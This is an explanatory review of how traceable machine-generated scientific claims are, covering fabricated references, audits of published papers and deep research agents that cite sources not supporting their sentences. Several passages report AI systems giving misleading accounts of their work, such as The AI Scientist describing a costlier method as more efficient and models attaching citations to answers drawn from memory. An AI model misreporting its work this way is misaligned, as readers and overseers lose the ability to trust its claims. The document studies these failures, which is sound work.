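# Provenance and traceability of machine-generated scientific claims

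## What it means to trace a scientific claim, and what checking costs without a source

A scientific claim is traceable if a reader can follow it back to the evidence for it. The evidence may be a passage in an earlier paper, a dataset, a computation or a proof. Footnotes and reference lists have served this purpose for centuries. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, make traceability harder to take for granted because they can produce a fluent, correct scientific sentence with no source behind it. People now use these models to answer scientific questions, write literature reviews and, increasingly, run experiments and draft the papers that report those experiments.

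A claim is a single statement that can be true or false and that someone can check separately, such as a reported number or a finding. A sentence often contains more than one claim. *RefVerifier* (Mocan, Angermeir and Kreitz, 2026) describes a tool for checking a manuscript against its references. If a sentence gives one method's accuracy and another's speed, the tool has to split it into two claims, each with its own reference. Provenance is the record of the sources, data, code and steps that produced a claim. A laboratory may keep a complete record on a private server, where readers of its paper can't use it to trace the claim. A citation may also lead readers to solid evidence that played no part in producing the claim, in which case it doesn't show where the claim came from.

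How a claim should be traced depends on the kind of claim, so not every sentence needs a page number. Writing about the humanities in *Traceable Scholarship*, Jing (2026) distinguishes a claim about what Kant wrote in a given text from an interpretation that draws several passages together. The first must lead back to the text, edition and page, while the interpretation must show all its evidence and the inference that connects it. Much of a scientific review article is of this second kind. For example, "most trials find a small effect" must lead back to a set of trials and a way of counting them, rather than to a single passage.

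### Stating a finding without consulting anything

During training, a model adjusts billions of internal numbers, its parameters, until it predicts text well. It does not store the training texts as a library it can search. When asked about a drug trial, it computes an answer word by word from the parameters, and may do so without consulting any document. Todd Carpenter, who heads the National Information Standards Organization, compared this with human memory in a June 2026 post on The Scholarly Kitchen, a blog about academic publishing. Most people can connect Einstein with E = mc², few can name the 1905 paper, and the paper that authors usually cite for the formula does not put it forward. A model may also have learned less about a paper than its prose suggests. Samsonau (2026), in *sciwrite-lint*, points out that the training data may have included only the abstract or title of a paywalled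 article, and that the model may then fill in plausible details without warning the user.

Such an answer can be traced to the training data in a limited way. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a system that finds word-for-word matches between a model's output and its training documents. Only a provider with access to the full training data can run it, and a match shows that the words occur in a document but does not show that the model learned the fact there.

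Retrieval gives a citation a definite document to point to, because software fetches documents and gives them to the model to read before or while it answers. Schreieder, Schopf and Färber (2025), in *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, surveyed 134 papers on generating text with evidence and found that most of the methods rely on external documents in this way. They also note that standard retrieval doesn't supply citations, so developers have to add them. In some systems, the software searches after the answer is written, looking for documents that fit the existing sentences.

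Even when a document is in the input, the model may not have used it. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false variant, typically a wrong date, and asked the question again. The six models they tested repeated the original value, which could only have come from memory, in 1.2% to 15.7% of the decidable cases. Except for the two smallest models, which rarely cited anything, they attached citations to these answers about as often as to their other answers. All six models were small by current standards, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best systems of late 2026, though within one model family the rate rose with size.

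Whether a claim really leads back to its evidence therefore comes down to four questions.

1. Does the cited source exist? A search in a bibliographic database usually settles this quickly. A citation to a work that does not exist is a fabricated reference.
2. Does the source support the claim? Someone has to read the relevant part in context and compare.
3. Did the claim come from that source? If so, the citation is faithful. Reading the source can't settle this, because a passage may agree with a sentence it did nothing to produce.
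4. If the claim reports new work, did the recorded work produce it? Here the checker needs the data, code and logs, and has to match the reported number to the right experiment, metric and run.

Confirming that a source exists does not show that it supports the claim. A real paper may contradict the sentence that cites it, and a real number in a log may come from an earlier, failed run.

### Why a missing link is expensive

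Suppose a machine-written report contains the claim that a drug cut relapses by 30%. If the claim links to a source passage, the checker only has to open that passage and compare the drug, the population and the number.

Without the link, the checker has to search the literature for studies the claim could rest on, read the candidates, and decide whether a trial reporting 28% in a different age group is the source, a garbled version of it, or a coincidence. Finding nothing does not refute the claim, because the search may have missed the right paper. The last resort is to repeat the study, which nobody will do for a clinical trial. The work therefore has no obvious limit and may not produce an answer.

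Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, found that checks were often inconclusive even under favorable conditions. They took 1,913 claims from chatbot answers to questions about misleading information on Japanese social media, and gave professional annotators up to ten candidate web pages for each claim. Almost every claim had pages to inspect. Annotation cost about $7.50 per claim, and 29.2% of claims still ended as "not enough information". The questions covered topics such as ambulance fees and gift tax, which are mostly much easier to look up than a result in materials science.

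The nearest evidence for research-level text comes from *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), which examined reports written by deep research agents, systems that search, read many sources and write up the result with citations. In the pilot, a single difficult claim could take hours to resolve, and one report could contain hundreds of claims. PhD-level specialists then checked reports in their own fields, with hidden test claims mixed in, four out of five of which contained a planted error. Working unassisted, the specialists judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. They reached 90.9% after rounds of auditing verdicts and evidence supplied by software. Some of that gain probably comes from seeing the same claims again, and the specialists saw suggested verdicts as well as sources. Still, the result suggests that people are much better at judging evidence laid out before them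 than at finding it, even in their own specialty.

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that a reviewer has four hours to check a report of 40 claims. If the report supplies the supporting passages, each claim takes 5 minutes to check and the whole report takes 200 minutes. Without them, each claim takes 45 minutes and the whole report would take 30 hours, so the reviewer can check only five claims in the time available. If four of the 40 claims are false, a reviewer who picks five at random has a 57% chance of missing all four. Choosing the most important claims instead helps, but still leaves 35 unchecked.

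The ninefold gap in this example is larger than any in the timing experiments. Guan (2026), in *Attributable by Construction*, measured checking times of 31 seconds per claim when summaries of news stories cited passages or documents, 14 seconds when they cited exact spans of text, and 9 seconds when they cited shorter spans tied to individual claims. Each system wrote its own summaries, and those that were faster to check also made better-supported claims, so the type of citation may not explain the whole difference. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, had members of the public check answers extracted from popular science articles. Participants took 45.8 seconds per answer with the full article and 33.0 seconds with three retrieved passages, at similar accuracy. The passages seemed to work somewhat less well for answers that combined several parts of an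 article, but that difference was not statistically significant.

The time saved is larger in absolute terms when people check whole papers. *FactReview* (2026) reports an experiment in which students with reviewing experience took 95.6 minutes per paper unaided and found 5.6 of the known issues. With a prepared report that tied claims to evidence, they took 24.8 minutes and found 9.4. The report also contained ready-made judgments, so the links to evidence account for only part of the improvement.

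In all three experiments, though, the slow group already had the relevant document, and no one was timed checking a claim without a source. The measured ratios, about 1.4 to 4, probably understate the gap for that case. Even at a ratio of 4, with 20 minutes per unsourced claim, the reviewer in the illustration checks 12 of the 40 claims.

### What the checker loses besides time

Even a checker who confirms an unsourced claim in another paper can't judge the quality of the evidence originally behind it. A relapse rate may come from a trial of 4,000 patients or a case series of nine, and the number alone doesn't show which. The checker also can't tell whether the original paper has been retracted. The Retraction Watch database lists more than 60,000 entries, by Samsonau's count, but a checker has to know which paper to look up.

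A subtler problem is double counting, in which two sentences in a report rest on the same small study and a reader without sources takes them for two findings that confirm each other. Human authors produce the same effect. Mocan and colleagues recall the best-known example, Greenberg's study of an unsubstantiated claim about muscle damage that spread through a network of 242 papers and gained authority from repetition alone. Greenberg could uncover this by mapping the citations between the papers, which would have been impossible if the claim had spread through unsourced chatbot answers.

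Finally, a reader puzzled by a machine-generated paper cannot write to its author for an explanation, as they could with a human paper. They can question a model, but its reply is newly generated text, not a record of what happened. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) discusses a paper by The AI Scientist, a system that runs experiments and writes them up. The paper reported improved training efficiency, although the new method had used 23% more computing operations and 18% more time. The logs recorded which code ran but not why higher accuracy had come to count as efficiency, so outside evaluators spent hours rereading code to reconstruct the reason. By Rasheed and colleagues' account, this took effort comparable to doing the research. They conclude that automated research can be of practical use only if verification takes far less effort than generation,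 and they turn this requirement into formal measures of audit effort.

They anticipate the reply that bigger models will solve the problem, and answer that a user needs to know which source supports which claim even when every claim is correct. This seems right, though if a system erred only once in ten thousand claims, most readers could reasonably stop checking most of them. But somebody would have to establish that error rate for the kind of question at hand by checking a sample, and each claim in the sample would take as much work to check as before.

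### Limits of the argument, and the human baseline

A traceable claim can be false. Guan's system guarantees that every summary sentence leads to a specific piece of source text but, as Guan states explicitly, not that the text supports the sentence. The source may also be wrong, outdated or disputed, or the writer may have picked it for its convenient result. A model's unsourced statement is often true, and calling it untraceable means only that the reader can't easily find out whether it is.

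Links also vary in how much checking work they save. *Verifiable by Construction* (2026) notes that, for medical questions, a citation to a whole document may leave the reader to search for the relevant part. Some links don't give access to the full text. Mocan and colleagues could retrieve it automatically for 57.6% of 992 references, and for only 35% in biomedicine. Readers also may not open the links they have.

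Human authors do not set a very high standard for citing sources accurately. Mogull (2017), in *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles*, pooled 15 studies that compared statements in medical papers with the sources they cited, and found a quotation error rate of 14.5%. Nearly two thirds of these errors were major, meaning the source failed to support the statement, contradicted it or dealt with something else. One paper cited an article for the link between alcohol and cancer of the esophagus, but the article was about treatment and never mentioned causes. One minor error was a reference to "42 patients" where the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

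*Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025), a larger and newer review, covers 46 studies and about 32,000 quotations. It found that 16.9% of quotations were wrong and 8.0% seriously wrong, with no improvement since research on the subject began in the 1980s. Its total differs in scope from Mogull's because it includes secondary quotations, where an author cites a review article for someone else's result, while Mogull keeps those separate. The denominator matters even more. An earlier review by Baethge and Jergas gave an error rate of 25.4%, largely because many of the underlying studies divided errors by the number of references, and papers often quote one reference several times. Recounted per quotation, the same studies give 17.0%. A comparison of machine and human error rates therefore has to count the same errors over the same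 denominator.

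## References to papers that do not exist: two audits of the published literature

The easiest thing to check about a citation is whether the cited paper exists, because the checker doesn't have to read it. Yet fabricated references have turned up in thousands of published papers since 2023. Two audits that appeared in May 2026 tried to count these references. One estimated about 147,000 for 2025 alone, while the other identified 4,046 over a little more than three years. Much of the difference comes from how they counted.

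### How a model composes a reference

A language model working from memory writes a reference piece by piece, and each piece only has to fit the topic and the pieces before it. The strict format of references is easy to imitate, so the result looks correct whether or not the paper exists.

*Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (Niimi, 2025) gives an example from marketing. When asked for recent papers on RFM analysis, which sorts customers by their buying habits, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 cited a nonexistent 2010 article by Chitturi, Raghunathan, Sciandra and Sikora called "RFM and CLV: Using Customer Data for Improved Decision Making". The journal, the opening words of the title and some of the surnames come from different real publications. The model made up the rest of the title, the volume number and the page numbers.

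Niimi then had the model suggest 100 papers on 20 computer science topics and checked each by hand. Fifteen references were right in every detail, 68 referred to a real paper but got some details wrong, and 17 matched no paper. The model did much better on highly cited papers, presumably because their details recur in the training data. Above roughly 1,250 citations, it could often reproduce a record almost word for word. It got titles and first authors right at lower citation counts than co-authors and journal names, while the publication year showed no relation to citation count. Niimi's explanation is that blogs and discussions mention titles and first authors, while page numbers rarely appear outside reference lists. That is plausible, though the evidence comes from one model and a small sample.

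Fabricated references in published papers show the same mixing. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, calls them "chimeric" when they combine parts of real publications into one that does not exist. One survey paper cited a real method, REPE, but credited it to Zhang, Chen and Zhao instead of Zhu, Cheng and four colleagues, altered the title and named the wrong conference. The reference also had a DOI, the permanent identifier publishers assign to an article, in the right format for that conference. A reader who searches for REPE finds a real method and may look no further. Other references have a working link that leads to a different paper.

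Error rates in tests vary widely. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GhostCite*, asked 13 models for references in 40 areas of computer science and found that the share of invalid references ranged from 14% to 95% across models. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, tested ten models in four fields and reports rates from 11.4% to 56.8%. However, Naser counted any reference without a strict match as fabricated, and 58.3% of these missed the threshold only narrowly. When Naser had another model search the web for 75 of these near misses, it identified 71 as real papers. With a looser threshold, the range is 9.3% to 23.8%.

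Models make the most errors when citing recent literature. All ten of Naser's models did worse when asked for "recent and influential" work than for "seminal and foundational" work. In Xu and colleagues' test, the share of invalid references rose from 28% for those dated 2000 to 99% for those dated 2025. Newer models are not always better. By Naser's strict count, the error rate for OpenAI's models fell from 45.3% with GPT-4o-mini to 11.4% with GPT-5-mini, while the rate for Anthropic's rose from 48.8% with Haiku 3.5 to 56.8% with Haiku 4.5.

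Neither study covers the strongest models of late 2026. A model that searches a database can copy a record instead of composing one. Xu and colleagues saw no consistent benefit from turning on web search, but they caution that their setting may not have activated the vendors' own search tools. The request also matters, since none of the 3,030 answers contained a formal citation when Naser asked the same questions without requesting references.

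### An estimate from 111 million references

In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. The papers came from three preprint servers, where authors post work before peer review, and from PubMed Central, an archive of journal articles in medicine and biology.

Zhao and colleagues used software to extract the title from each reference and look for it in an index built from Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex, two large catalogs of academic work. This matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the others were not academic works, or had titles that the software had extracted badly. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, removed references that did not look academic, which left 2.33% unmatched, and a second attempt at extracting the titles reduced this to 1.54%. Zhao and colleagues then searched Google Scholar and accepted a reference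 if the search returned a clear match, or if several papers had cited a work with the same title. The second criterion probably lowers their estimate of fabricated references, because a fabricated reference that several authors had copied would be accepted.

The references still unmatched include real papers that the catalogs miss, so Zhao and colleagues do not call any individual reference fabricated. The unmatched rate was fairly stable until ChatGPT came out in late 2022, so they treat that earlier rate as the normal error of their method and count only the excess above it as fabricated. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that 0.5% of references were unmatched in 2022 and 0.9% in 2025. The estimate would be 0.4%, or 400 in every 100,000 references, but nobody could tell which 400 of the 900 unmatched references were fabricated.

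| Repository | References examined | Estimated fabricated share, August 2025 | Estimated number that month |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv (physics, mathematics, computer science) | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv (biology) | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN (social sciences, law, humanities) | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The monthly numbers add up to about 12,700. Zhao and colleagues reached 146,932 for all of 2025 by assuming that the trends up to August continued through December. Almost two thirds of the August total comes from PubMed Central, and that number appears to be scaled up from the 10% sample, which contains fewer than 300,000 references in an average month. A small error in the PubMed Central rate would therefore shift the annual total considerably.

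The method also depends on the normal error rate staying at its 2022 level. If authors now cite more very recent preprints or technical reports that the catalogs cover badly, some of the excess references are to real works. But it would be odd for this to cause a sharp rise in four repositories that cover different subjects and record references differently. Other evidence also points to language models. Fields whose abstracts show more signs of machine-assisted writing have higher rates, with a correlation of 0.44, and the names in the excess references are less likely to belong to anyone with a publication record.

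Zhao and colleagues found the rise spread thinly over many papers, though they had expected that a few heavily contaminated ones might account for it. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched grew by 3.6 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched grew by only 0.1. This is probably because authors add a few of a model's suggestions to an otherwise real list without checking them. A spot check can easily miss these references. If one of a paper's 40 references is fabricated, a reviewer who looks up five at random has an 87.5% chance of missing it.

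Moderators at arXiv screen submissions before posting them, but auditing reference lists is not part of their job. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 rejected manuscripts and found a fabrication rate of 2.2% by August 2025, several times the rate in accepted ones. The moderators were evidently rejecting papers for other faults that tend to accompany fabricated references. Even so, an estimated 78.8% of the references to non-existent works passed moderation.

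Peer review removed few fabricated references. Zhao and colleagues compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints containing unmatched references with their published versions and report that 85.3% of the fabricated references remained. Some unmatched references are real works missing from the catalogs, which a good editor would keep, so the true survival rate of fabrications may be somewhat lower.

### Counting individual cases in medical papers

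Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published the second audit as a letter in The Lancet. It covered nearly 2.5 million papers in PubMed Central's open access collection, published between January 2023 and mid-February 2026. Their software checked references one at a time, and an AI system separated fabrications from harmless discrepancies such as abbreviated titles.

A press release from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the co-authors works, gives the total as 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) gives 4,406, apparently by swapping two digits. It also reports that one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025, and one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026. Models improved over the same period, so growing use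 presumably outweighed any gain in accuracy.

Most of the affected papers (91%) had only one or two fabricated references, though in one paper 18 of 30 were fake. Publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers by the time of the audit. Some of those papers had been out for only a few weeks, and many journals probably did not know about the problem, so the figure is better evidence of a lack of checking than of a refusal to correct known errors.

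Ella Flemyng, head of research integrity at Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, told Retraction Watch that the letter gave too little detail about its methods. The team had validated its approach on 500 records. If the system wrongly flagged one real reference in 100,000, it would produce about 970 false alarms across the 97.1 million references checked, nearly a quarter of the references it flagged. A sample of 500 could rule this out only if it were drawn from the flagged references rather than from all references.

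### Why one total is so much larger

Zhao and colleagues covered more fields, but that explains only part of the difference. Both audits include PubMed Central papers from 2025. The other audit found fabricated references in one paper in 458. With about 1.4 fabricated references per affected paper and about 39 references checked per paper, that is roughly 0.008% of references. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for August 2025 is 0.27%, more than 30 times as high.

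The biggest reason is probably which references were checked. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that Topaz's team started with 125.6 million references but checked only the 97.1 million with a PubMed identifier, the number of a record in the main index of medical literature. A paper that doesn't exist has no such record, so a fabricated reference could enter the count only if someone, or some publisher's software, had attached another paper's number to it. A reader commenting on the Retraction Watch article suspects that the most blatant fakes are among the 28.5 million references left out. This seems likely, but nobody has published a check of them.

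The audits also set different standards of proof. Topaz's team counted a reference as fabricated only when the software gave a reason to, so it missed other cases and the Lancet total is probably far too low. Zhao and colleagues counted the entire excess, including any part of it that has another cause. Their larger estimate could be too high or too low. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), which compares the two audits, also warns about gaps in the databases and real works that no index lists. An editor correcting particular papers needs a list of individual cases, but the population estimate is more useful for judging how much of the literature is affected.

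### False alarms

İlter's work shows how badly wrong an automated count can be. In January 2026 İlter reported that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent survey papers on language models could not be traced. İlter checked again after a reader's question and withdrew the figure in November. The new count was 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

The first audit extracted references from PDF files. Where the space after a DOI had disappeared, the software joined the DOI to the next words, failed to find the combined string, and counted the identifier as invented. It also mistook fragments of tables for references and extracted nothing from 16 of the 50 papers. İlter later traced all 939 supposed phantoms. Of these, 652 led to the work that had been cited, and 208 matched no reference in the papers' source files. The remaining 79 were not fabricated either, and the first audit missed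 all 13 references that were.

For the second audit, İlter took the references from the authors' source files and reviewed by hand the 326 that software could not settle, with an AI assistant preparing the verdicts. Most of these 326 references were real. Even the improved software had listed only five of the 13 fabrications as likely fakes, because the other eight looked like real titles slightly misquoted. Two of the fabrications carried the correct arXiv identifier of the paper they distorted, so they would have passed a simple link check. No second person checked the verdicts, which is a weakness of the study.

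Xu and colleagues ran into the same problem on a larger scale when their software flagged 2,530 of the 2.2 million references in 56,381 papers from eight AI and security conferences. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking the flagged references and found that 1,301 were real papers, 490 were websites or other non-academic sources, and 739 were invalid. Of the invalid references, 603 were untraceable and the rest had serious errors. If a conference had rejected papers because of the flags alone, about 70% of the flags it acted on would have been false alarms.

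Sometimes even a manual check is inconclusive. Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, checked 35 model-written references that their software had labeled "unresolved". They judged 16 to be fabricated and four to be real, and could not decide about the other 15. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of computing education research, therefore counts a reference as fabricated only if repeated manual searches fail and some of its bibliographic information is demonstrably false. This narrow definition protects honest authors who cite obscure work, but it misses some fabrications.

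False alarms distort Zhao, Wang and colleagues' estimate less than they would a simple count, because subtracting the baseline removes constant errors. Xu and colleagues' results also support the idea of a baseline, with people citing untraceable works before language models could have supplied them. An average of 0.89% of the conference papers had at least one invalid reference between 2020 and 2024, and the share rose to 1.61% in 2025.

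İlter's 0.14% is still well below the 0.39% estimated for arXiv, even though surveys about language models seem a likely place to find machine-written references. This is only a weak reason to suspect that the arXiv estimate is too high, because 11 of İlter's 13 cases came from two papers, and a different choice of 50 papers could easily have given a rate near zero or twice as high.

### What the reviewers at NeurIPS missed

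NeurIPS is one of the most prestigious AI conferences, and three to five experts review each submission. After the 2025 conference, the AI-detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 of the 5,290 accepted papers and reported 100 fabricated references in 53 of them. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (Ansari, 2026) sorts these references by what was wrong with them.

Two of the references were unfinished templates. One of them credited its paper to "Firstname Lastname and Others" and had a note in place of the web address, so a reviewer could have spotted it without looking anything up. Ansari classed 66 as complete inventions, including an article by "John Smith and Jane Doe" in a real engineering journal. A title search would have exposed most of these in a minute or two. Another 27 mixed real and false details. One listed nine power engineers who had published together in 2020, but gave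 the wrong title, volume and pages. A reviewer would have had to compare the whole entry with the publisher's record to catch that.

About a third of the 100 references had an identifier belonging to another paper, as either their main or a secondary fault. A reviewer who followed the link to a genuine paper might well have checked no further. The coding scheme gave every reference both a primary and a secondary label, so the finding Ansari stresses, that every reference combined at least two kinds of deception, means little.

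Ansari found a far higher share of complete inventions than Naser, who found that only 6% of fabricated references resembled no real work. Ansari studied references that had survived into accepted papers, while Naser studied raw model output. They also classified complete inventions differently. Naser's software measured similarity to the nearest title in a database, whereas Ansari relied on GPTZero's notes about each case. It is therefore still unclear whether models mostly invent references or mostly distort real ones.

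Reviewers miss such references mainly because they don't check them. Of the 30 reviewers in Xu and colleagues' survey, 23 said they did not check references thoroughly and 24 had never suspected a fake one. The sample is small, but the answers make sense given the workload. At two minutes per reference, a list of 40 would take 80 minutes, and NeurIPS received 21,575 submissions in 2025. Software could do the first pass, and Topaz's team recommends automated checks before peer review. A person would still need to look at whatever the software flags, as Xu and colleagues' false alarms show.

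Once in print, a fabricated reference can start to look real. Ansari traced one of the NeurIPS references to an earlier preprint whose first version contained the same fake entry, which its authors later corrected. A model may have learned the entry from that preprint. Ordinary errors spread similarly. Xu and colleagues found a wrong title for AugMix, a well-known paper on image recognition, in 16 conference papers. The error probably came from the "cite" button on a website that hosts peer reviews. Zhao and colleagues report a growing number of Google Scholar entries for publications that don't exist, which are listed only because other papers cite them. Someone who checks a reference on Google Scholar may therefore find the fake listed there, and better models won't remove fakes that are already listed.

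### How much an invented reference matters

Mohammad Hosseini, who studies research integrity at Northwestern University, called the Lancet audit "simplistic" in comments to Retraction Watch. He objected that it treats all fabricated references alike, although many have no bearing on a paper's conclusions. If an introduction cites an invented source for the statement that diabetes is common, for example, removing the reference would not change the paper's results. But in *Hallucinated citations produced by generative artificial intelligence may constitute research misconduct*, Hosseini and David Resnik, of the US National Institutes of Health, argue that inventing references may amount to fabricating data when the references function as data, as they do in a review that combines the findings of the studies it cites.

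Most affected papers have only one or two fabricated references, which suggests that many of the cases are minor. But Topaz's team found a fabrication rate 57% higher in review articles than in other papers, and references are most likely to serve as evidence in reviews. Even a trivial fabricated reference gives readers a reason to doubt the rest of the list, since it shows that the authors cited at least one work they had never opened. Zhao and colleagues found that the real references in affected papers lean toward prominent authors, as the fabricated ones do, which hints that a model chose some of the real ones too.

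Hosseini also argues that inaccurate, biased or incomplete AI-generated citations to real works are a bigger problem than invented ones. Zhao and colleagues agree that real papers cited for claims they don't make are more common and harder to detect. A model with a good search tool may stop inventing titles altogether but still miscite real papers, and all its references would pass the checks used in the two audits.

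## Real papers that do not support the claim: the citations of deep research agents

Deep research agents rarely cite papers that do not exist. Most of their bad citations point to a real paper or web page that does not support the sentence citing it.

*OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) describes a model with access to medical databases that was asked about the long-term safety of mRNA vaccines. The model answered that efficacy against symptomatic COVID-19 had stayed at about 91%, and cited a PubMed record. The record exists, but it belongs to an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine. The figure was roughly correct and the model had named the right trial in its answer, so only the identifier was wrong.

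### How a statement loses its source

A deep research agent usually consists of several components that pass text to one another. In AI-Q, an open-source system from the chipmaker Nvidia, a search service returns web pages and a short summary of them. A small language model, the researcher, turns this material into notes with citations, and a stronger model, the orchestrator, writes the report from the notes. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traces single sentences of finished reports back through these steps.

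One report stated that the US Space Force planned to put tracking data on objects near the Moon into shared databases, and it linked to real articles about the Space Force. The search service introduced the error when its summary described such a plan, which none of the pages it was summarizing mentioned. The researcher accurately repeated the summary's claim in its notes and attached the addresses that the search service had supplied. The orchestrator then condensed the notes accurately and kept the citations.

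In another case the researcher made the mistake. It wrote in its note that large pension investors hold 6–7% of their assets in infrastructure, and cited an OECD survey that does not support the figure. The figure came from other documents the researcher had read but did not cite. The orchestrator copied the figure and the citation together. A reader who checks the survey won't find the figure, and can't tell whether the agent made it up or took it from another source.

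Misplaced citations of this kind are common in chatbots too. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) examined answers from ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. Cited sources supported most of the claims that could be traced, but the supporting source was often cited for a different sentence. Another 14% to 53% of claims, depending on the system and setting, matched pages that the search returned but the answer never cited.

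The search can also bring in the wrong papers. As Rasheed and colleagues explain, retrieval software typically ranks documents by how similar they are to the query. A search for evidence that a treatment reduces a symptom will return papers that mention both, whether they confirm the effect, refute it or study something else. The model has to read the papers to tell them apart, and often it doesn't. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) found that Luna, a version of OpenAI's GPT-5.6, opened only 19% of the documents it cited, while Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. For the rest, Luna worked from search snippets with a median length of 585 characters. A snippet that short will rarely include the limitations discussed later in the paper.

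Hirsch and colleagues ran AI-Q on 20 research questions. In its reports, 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation had one that supported them. They traced 84.7% of the errors to the orchestrator, even though it made mistakes in only 30.9% of its sentences, compared with 70.8% for the researcher component. This is partly because the trace starts from the finished report and stops at the first faulty step, so it attributes an error to the orchestrator whenever both components made a mistake. About 70% of the orchestrator's errors were citation mistakes rather than invented content. Most often it had left out a citation that was in the notes, which better software could restore.

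Combining several documents seems to be the riskiest step. In MS-Agent, a rival system, 0.9% of the sampled sentences in summaries of single web pages had mistakes, compared with 62.0% in AI-Q's search summaries, which cover several pages each. Different models wrote the two kinds of summary, which may explain some of the difference. Hirsch and colleagues then gave AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes. On a larger set of 50 questions, the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7%. The standard errors are about four percentage points, so the gain could be due to chance.

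### Checking 4,649 real citations

Jeong collected 12,553 biomedical questions that research has not yet settled. To answer them, a model has to find evidence and work out what it shows, whereas a test question with a known answer often has a known source, and a model can pass by reproducing that paper. Three open-weight models, GLM-5.1, Qwen3.6 and DeepSeek-V4, answered questions from the collection using ten tools that search biomedical databases.

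Jeong checked whether each identifier in the agents' citations led to a real record, and then whether that record supported the claim. Of 4,863 identifiers, only about 35 (0.7%) had no matching record. GLM-5.1 did worst, inventing about 15% of its identifiers, mostly clinical trial registration numbers. Jeong's first count of fabrications was more than ten times too high because the software treated temporary refusals by busy databases as missing records.

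For the second level, Jeong used a language model to compare each claim with the title and abstract of the cited record. GLM-5.1 was the main judge, and Jeong repeated the comparison with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

| Model that wrote the answer | Real citations | Wrong paper (GLM-5.1 as judge) | Wrong paper (Opus 4.7 as judge) | Partly support the claim | Fully support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
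| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% | 45.8% | 41.2% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% | 49.9% | 29.8% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% | 39.2% | 4.1% |
| All three | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% | 46.7% | 37.4% |

"Wrong paper" here means that the judge found no support for the claim in the record. This includes mistyped identifiers, as in the vaccine example, which a reader can spot from the title. It also includes papers on the right topic that show something else, and catching those requires reading the paper. The overall rate mainly reflects DeepSeek-V4, which supplied 72% of the citations.

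The two judges' estimates of how common the problem is differ by a third. On a sample of 118 citations, their verdicts agreed fairly well, with a kappa of 0.755, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. But two language models may make the same mistakes. In a small check by people without medical expertise, kappa was only 0.29 and 0.51, and they flagged fewer citations than the models did. Jeong therefore treats 15.9% as an estimate that depends on the judge until medical experts have checked a sample. GLM-5.1 also judged its own citations. It was stricter than Opus 4.7 on the other two models' citations and more lenient on its own, which may be a sign of bias, though 97 citations are too few to be sure.

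Reading only abstracts could make a citation look worse than it is, since many details appear only in the body of a paper. This doesn't seem to explain the citations to wrong papers, because a judge with access to the full text still put the rate of wrong papers at 16.1% in a sample of 149. It could explain some of the partial support, which is the largest category and the hardest to interpret. Jeong's text at one point gives the partial share as 28.1%, but the numbers for the three models add up to 46.7%. A partly supporting paper might confirm a drug's effect, but in mice, or confirm one of two facts in a sentence, and these could mislead a reader to very different degrees.

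Opus 4.7's wrong-paper rate of 10.6% looks less alarming next to the human baseline, since Baethge and Jergas found that 8.0% of quotations in medical papers were seriously wrong. Jeong's questions were also unusually hard to cite for, because few papers on an unsettled question support the exact claim being made. But the two rates come from quite different procedures, as the reviewers behind the human figure generally compared quotations with the cited articles themselves.

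Jeong also had a model write reference answers for some of the questions, intending to use them in grading. Nearly all the cited papers were real, but in a sample of roughly 360 citations, about 74% did not support the claim. Jeong kept the answers only as background for drafting the grading criteria. Using their citations as a standard would have penalized models for citing better papers.

### More searching, less accurate citations

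In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models, including leading commercial ones from early 2026, on research questions from many fields. Each model searched the web and wrote a report with links. Software checked whether each link opened. A language model then judged whether the linked page was about the same topic as the sentence citing it, and whether the page confirmed the facts in that sentence.

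For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links opened and at least 80% of pages were on topic. The pages confirmed the facts less often, from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. With GPT-5.4, 94% of pages were on topic but only 48% confirmed the facts, so nearly half of its citations led to pages that were on topic but did not confirm the facts. A reader who only skimmed those pages could miss this.

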